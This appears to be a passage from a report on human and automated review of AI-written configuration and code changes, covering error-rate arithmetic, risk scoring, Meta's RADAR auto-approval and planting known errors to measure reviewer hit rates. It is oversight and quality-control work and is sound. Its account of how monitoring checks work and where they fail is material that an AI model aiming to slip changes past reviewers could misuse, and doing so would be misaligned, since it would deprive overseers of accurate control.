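The checks also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 5% of the 900 correct changes, the team gets 105 alerts, 45 of them false. At 15 minutes each, the false ones take about 11 hours. People may also get used to overriding alerts. If they override one in five of the 60 correct alerts, 12 more wrong changes ship, and the total in the middle row rises from 24 to 36.

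### Why multiplying miss rates can mislead

The middle row gives the same result as multiplying two miss rates. The checks miss 40% of the wrong changes and people miss 60%, so 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% get past both. As with two AI reviewers, this works only if the misses are independent, so that people are as likely to miss an error that got past the checks as any other error. The exact formula is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{checks miss}) \times P(\text{people miss} \mid \text{checks missed})$$

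The vertical bar means "given that".

A hit rate measured on a general mix of errors may be too high for the errors that get past the checks, because many errors that are easy for a check to catch are also easy for a person. Suppose people would catch 40 of the original 100 errors, but 32 of those are among the 60 that the checks catch. People would then catch only 8 of the remaining 40, and 32 would ship. The correlation between the checks' misses and the people's misses would be 0.33, which is lower than the rough estimate of 0.57 for two Claude models reviewing the same patches.

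Analyses of fault detection often ignore such dependence, according to *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016). Its model gives each fault a separate difficulty for each technique. The more closely the difficulties match, the less a second technique adds. AI reviewers and people may well find the same faults difficult. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers caught fewer bugs in large, mixed changes and fewer that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. People accept more wrong revisions when code is complex.

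People may also search less carefully after a machine has already looked. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on boards, either alone or with a robot partner. Those with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects over five occasions, and those working alone found 4.2. If the 40% hit rate in the example fell by the same proportion, to 31%, about 27 wrong changes would ship instead of 24. The drop could be larger at work, since people in a laboratory know someone is watching them, as the researchers acknowledge in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*.

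### A light review of everything or a thorough review of a fifth

After the checks flag 105 changes, 895 remain, 40 of them wrong. The team could review all 895 lightly and catch 40% of the errors, or review the riskiest fifth thoroughly, catch 80% of the errors in that fifth, and ship the rest unread.

If the riskiest fifth of changes holds 70% of the errors, thorough reviewers see 28 of the 40 and catch about 22. About 18 errors ship, compared with 24 under the light review. Thorough reviewers miss about 6 of those 18, and the other 12 are in changes that nobody reads.

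The result depends on how well the team picks the fifth. If *s* is the share of errors in the selected changes, the thorough review catches more when:

$$s \times H_{\text{thorough}} > H_{\text{light}}$$

Suppose close reading catches 80% of errors and light reading catches 40%. Reading only a fifth of the changes closely then catches as many errors as reading all of them lightly if that fifth contains half of the errors. If it contains only 40%, about 27 wrong changes ship, which is more than if the team had read everything lightly.

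A light review of 895 changes at 5 minutes each takes about 75 hours, the same as a thorough review of 179 changes at 25 minutes each. If a thorough review needs 40 minutes per change, the total rises to about 119 hours. In the same time, reviewers could give all 895 changes a light review of 8 minutes each, which might catch more than 40% of errors and is the fairer comparison.

Thoroughly reviewing a fifth of the changes also interrupts fewer people, because reviewers read fewer correct changes that they could wrongly flag. If they wrongly flag 10% of the correct changes they read, the light review produces about 86 false alarms and the thorough one about 15.

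### Whether risk scores can find the right fifth

Large companies have tested something close to this on program code. Meta, which owns Facebook, gives each code change a score for how likely it is to cause a severe incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, checked several scoring models against past incidents:

| Changes with the highest scores | Incidents caught by a simple statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
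|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 18.7% | About 26% |
| Top 10% | 27.9% | About 42% |
| Top 50% | 84.6% | About 89% |

The best language model had extra training on past changes, some of which had caused incidents. The paper gives no figure for the top fifth, but its other figures allow an estimate if incidents become steadily rarer further down the ranking. The top fifth would then contain 42% to 46% of incidents in the simple model's ranking, just short of break-even, and 54% to 75% in the language model's. The 70% in the worked example is therefore possible but optimistic.

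*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from Amazon's Prime Video. Of 2,980 code changes, 149 had caused incidents. A model that used measurements of the code caught 79% of those 149, and 93% of its flags were right, so it flagged only about 4% of all changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given each change and six labelled examples, caught about as many, but only 16% of its flags were right, and it flagged about a quarter of all changes. That would be far too many to block, but a team that wants to review roughly a fifth of its changes could use such a list.

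The size of a change was a poor guide to its risk. Kurup and colleagues scored each model on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching risky changes and avoiding false alarms. A model given only measures of how much had changed, such as the number of lines, scored 0.57, while one given only measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, scored 0.81. But structural measures won't help much with a three-line access policy.

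A bigger problem for configuration is that both companies trained their models on incidents, which are failures that someone noticed. The Acme policy would never have caused an incident, so a model trained on incident records would learn to score changes like it as safe. To score configuration, a team needs examples of intent errors, including ones that broke nothing, and few teams will have enough to train a model.

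Meta now uses its risk score to approve some code changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR. To skip human review, an AI-written change must come from an approved source, have a low enough risk score, and be approved by an AI reviewer whose confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high.

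These figures don't show that the changes were as safe as they would have been with human review, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. Meta could test this by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well and comparing the results.

Risk can also guide a reviewer within a single change. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool for reviewing AI-written code that spans several files. They conclude that the main difficulty is trust calibration, or matching the effort spent on each part of a change to its risk. Their prototype marks the risk of each file and line, and an AI judge adds red, yellow or green lights. After watching an animated demonstration, 63% of the 43 practitioners surveyed expected the tool to reduce their review effort. Nobody used it for real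 reviews, so it's unknown whether it would help people catch more errors.

In the first workshop, "intent misalignment" was the second most common complaint after broken code. The researchers set both aside as problems to solve while the AI is writing the code, so the tool doesn't focus on intent errors.

The practitioners also suggested marking rarely changed files as riskier. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, advises extra caution with files that change often, because frequent changes may signal bugs. Both ideas sound reasonable, so a team should test any such rule on its own past errors before relying on it.

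### Rules for what goes to people

Without a trained model, a team can start with four rules that software can apply automatically:

| Send a change to a person if | Reason | How software can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Its intent is not written down in a form that a program can test | No check can compare the change with the request | The change has no test of its own |
| It grants broad permissions | An overly broad permission rarely causes a visible failure | A solver finds access beyond the named resources, or a name contains an asterisk |
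| Nobody could undo its effects | Rollback won't help | The plan deletes or replaces stored data, or the change exposes private files |
| A check failed or did not run | Nothing has filtered out the errors that the check would catch | The record of checks is incomplete |

In the worked example, 10% of changes are wrong before the semantic checks, and 4.5% of those that pass are wrong. A change that skipped the checks is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrong as one that passed. A team should treat a check that timed out as a failure.

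The Acme policy would go to a person under the first three rules. It had a plain-English request but no test, its bucket name contained an asterisk, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a payroll file.

Reviewers also need someone to ask about a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. Software can return changes that lack a named owner or a stated purpose before they reach a reviewer.

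Some of Meta's rules would also suit configuration. Each set of instructions that Meta gives its code-writing AI must go 60 days without causing an incident before RADAR can merge the resulting changes. Approved changes then wait for a fixed period, during which a person can still reject them. Each set of instructions also has a daily limit, which is useful for configuration because an AI that misunderstands a standard request may repeat the mistake in every account it manages.

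The rules will miss some errors, so people should also read a random sample of the changes the rules let through. The sample has to be large. In the example, 716 changes ship unread and 12 of them are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain fewer than one wrong change on average. Even if reviewers who never miss an error found none in the sample, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or about 40 wrong changes among the 716.

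### Whether to add a second reviewer

If two people each catch 40% of the remaining 40 errors and their misses are independent, about 14 wrong changes ship, compared with 24 with one reviewer. The second reading doubles the review time, and people may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with simulated X-ray images in which people searched for a rare letter. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9% between them, more than the roughly 64% expected from two independent people with the solo hit rate. Individually, pair members did slightly better than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6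 for people working alone.

In another experiment, Cymek let the second inspector see marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped appearing, second inspectors did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone.

Sharing a different task gave a worse result in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where people checked an automated system while doing other work. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. Configuration reviewers usually have other work too, so this study may be the closer comparison.

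These findings suggest that the second reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the first one's comments, and that each reviewer should get individual results. But neither precaution helps when both reviewers lack the same information, for example if neither knows that Acme's payroll bucket exists.

Each additional reviewer helps less. A summary of research on code inspection in Communications of the ACM cites an experiment in which four reviewers were no more effective than two, and recommends using two or three. Non-response also grew with the number of invitations in *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018), which reports that 16% to 66% of code changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded.

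Naming an individual reviewer helps. When engineers at Meta assigned a review only to a group, the company picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), this cut time in review by 11.6% without significantly changing how long reviewers spent reading. A team could name one reviewer for most selected changes and two for irreversible ones.

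### How to plant errors

The team can't learn its hit rate from real errors alone, because it doesn't know how many got through. Planting a known number of errors lets it calculate what share of them reviewers catch. Cymek notes that airport X-ray machines similarly add fake threats to images of real bags, so screeners see threats more often, which helps them detect real ones.

The best planted errors are copies of intent errors that the team discovered late. If the team has only a few of these, someone can take a correct change and add a fault of a known kind, such as an extra asterisk, a missing deny rule or the wrong type of cluster. Each planted error should pass the same checks as a real change, or it will be rejected before a reviewer sees it. The team should record whether the reviewer could have found the cue, so that when a reviewer misses an error, the team can tell whether they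 needed better information or more careful reading.

Planted errors should appear in different places. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 people reviewed code with two planted bugs in separate files. People found a bug more often when its file came first. If planted errors always came at the top of a change, the measured hit rate would be too high.

The team also needs correct changes to measure false alarms. Ordinary changes from the queue need a careful check first, because they may contain errors that nobody has found. The correct changes should arrive the same way as the planted errors, with the same kinds of author names and descriptions.

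A planted error must never reach the live system. The deployment software should block it, using a list of planted errors that reviewers can't see. Before the first round, the team should approve a harmless planted change and confirm that the software blocks it. The team should withdraw each planted change soon after the reviewer's verdict, before anyone builds on it.

Staff should know that the programme exists, what it measures and who sees the results, but not when the next planted error will appear. If they discover a secret test by accident, they may suspect that every odd change is another test. Managers shouldn't punish reviewers for missing errors, because reviewers can protect themselves by flagging everything.

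Planting errors may change how people review. Adding 50 planted errors and 50 correct changes to the queue of 895 would double the share of wrong changes, from 4.5% to 9%. People tend to miss rare targets, so reviewers may catch more errors when errors are more common. A permanent programme could help them catch more real errors too, but a single round might overstate their usual hit rate.

The team can also use planted errors to count how many errors the checks and the reviewers both miss, instead of assuming that their misses are independent. It runs a set of errors through the checks, then gives all of them to reviewers without showing the alerts.

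### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The measured hit rate is 40%, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result. A common formula for the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

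Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96. For 20 out of 50, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the test can't yet show whether reviewers meet a target of, say, 50%. In the worked example, that range means between 18 and 29 wrong changes would ship.

For a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, the team can use a simpler formula with the least favourable rate, 50%:

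$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

At eight planted errors a month, measuring the overall catch rate takes a year. Measuring it for each kind of error takes longer because each kind has fewer examples. If reviewers catch 4 of 10 overly broad permissions, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate on that kind of error runs from 17% to 69%.

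To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the detection rate from 40% to 60%, the team needs about 95 planted errors before the improvement and another 95 after it. It should spread them across many reviewers and kinds of change, because fifty verdicts from two people measure the whole team's performance less precisely than the interval suggests.

### Comparing two reviewers

Suppose reviewer A catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct changes, while reviewer B catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. The measure *d′* shows which of them is better at telling wrong changes from correct ones:

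| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | Caught, of 40 wrong | Wrongly flagged, of 855 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | 32 | 257 |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 24 | 43 |

Reviewer A catches more errors, but Reviewer B is better at telling wrong changes from correct ones. If B became suspicious enough to flag 30% of the correct changes, the standard model predicts a hit rate of about 91%, higher than A's. So B may only need a reminder that missing a broad permission is a serious error. A needs better information or training, because being less suspicious would reduce A's hits along with the false alarms.

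These scores need many correct changes as well as many planted errors. If B's 5% comes from one false alarm in 20 correct changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. That uncertainty alone puts B's *d′* between about 1.0 and 2.6, so B might be worse than A. The formula also fails when a rate is 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the total, so that no false alarms in 20 changes counts as 0.5 out of 21.

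### Signs that the arrangement is failing

If reviewers approve without comment more often and catch a smaller share of the planted errors, they are probably reading less carefully. If they still catch the same share, the team doesn't need to act on the silent approvals.

Reviewers may also start to ignore alerts. The team can track how often they override a check and whether they give a reason, and it can plant a few errors that a check will flag. If reviewers override those alerts too, the team should reduce the check's false alarms or have the software require a second person's approval for an override.

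Reviewers may learn to recognise planted changes, perhaps because they come from an unfamiliar account or arrive on the first Monday of the month. The hit rate then rises while the team keeps discovering real errors late. If reviewers flag the programme's correct changes more often than similar changes from the ordinary queue, they are recognising them by how they arrive. The team can also ask reviewers to guess which changes were planted, and redesign the next round if their guesses are better than chance.
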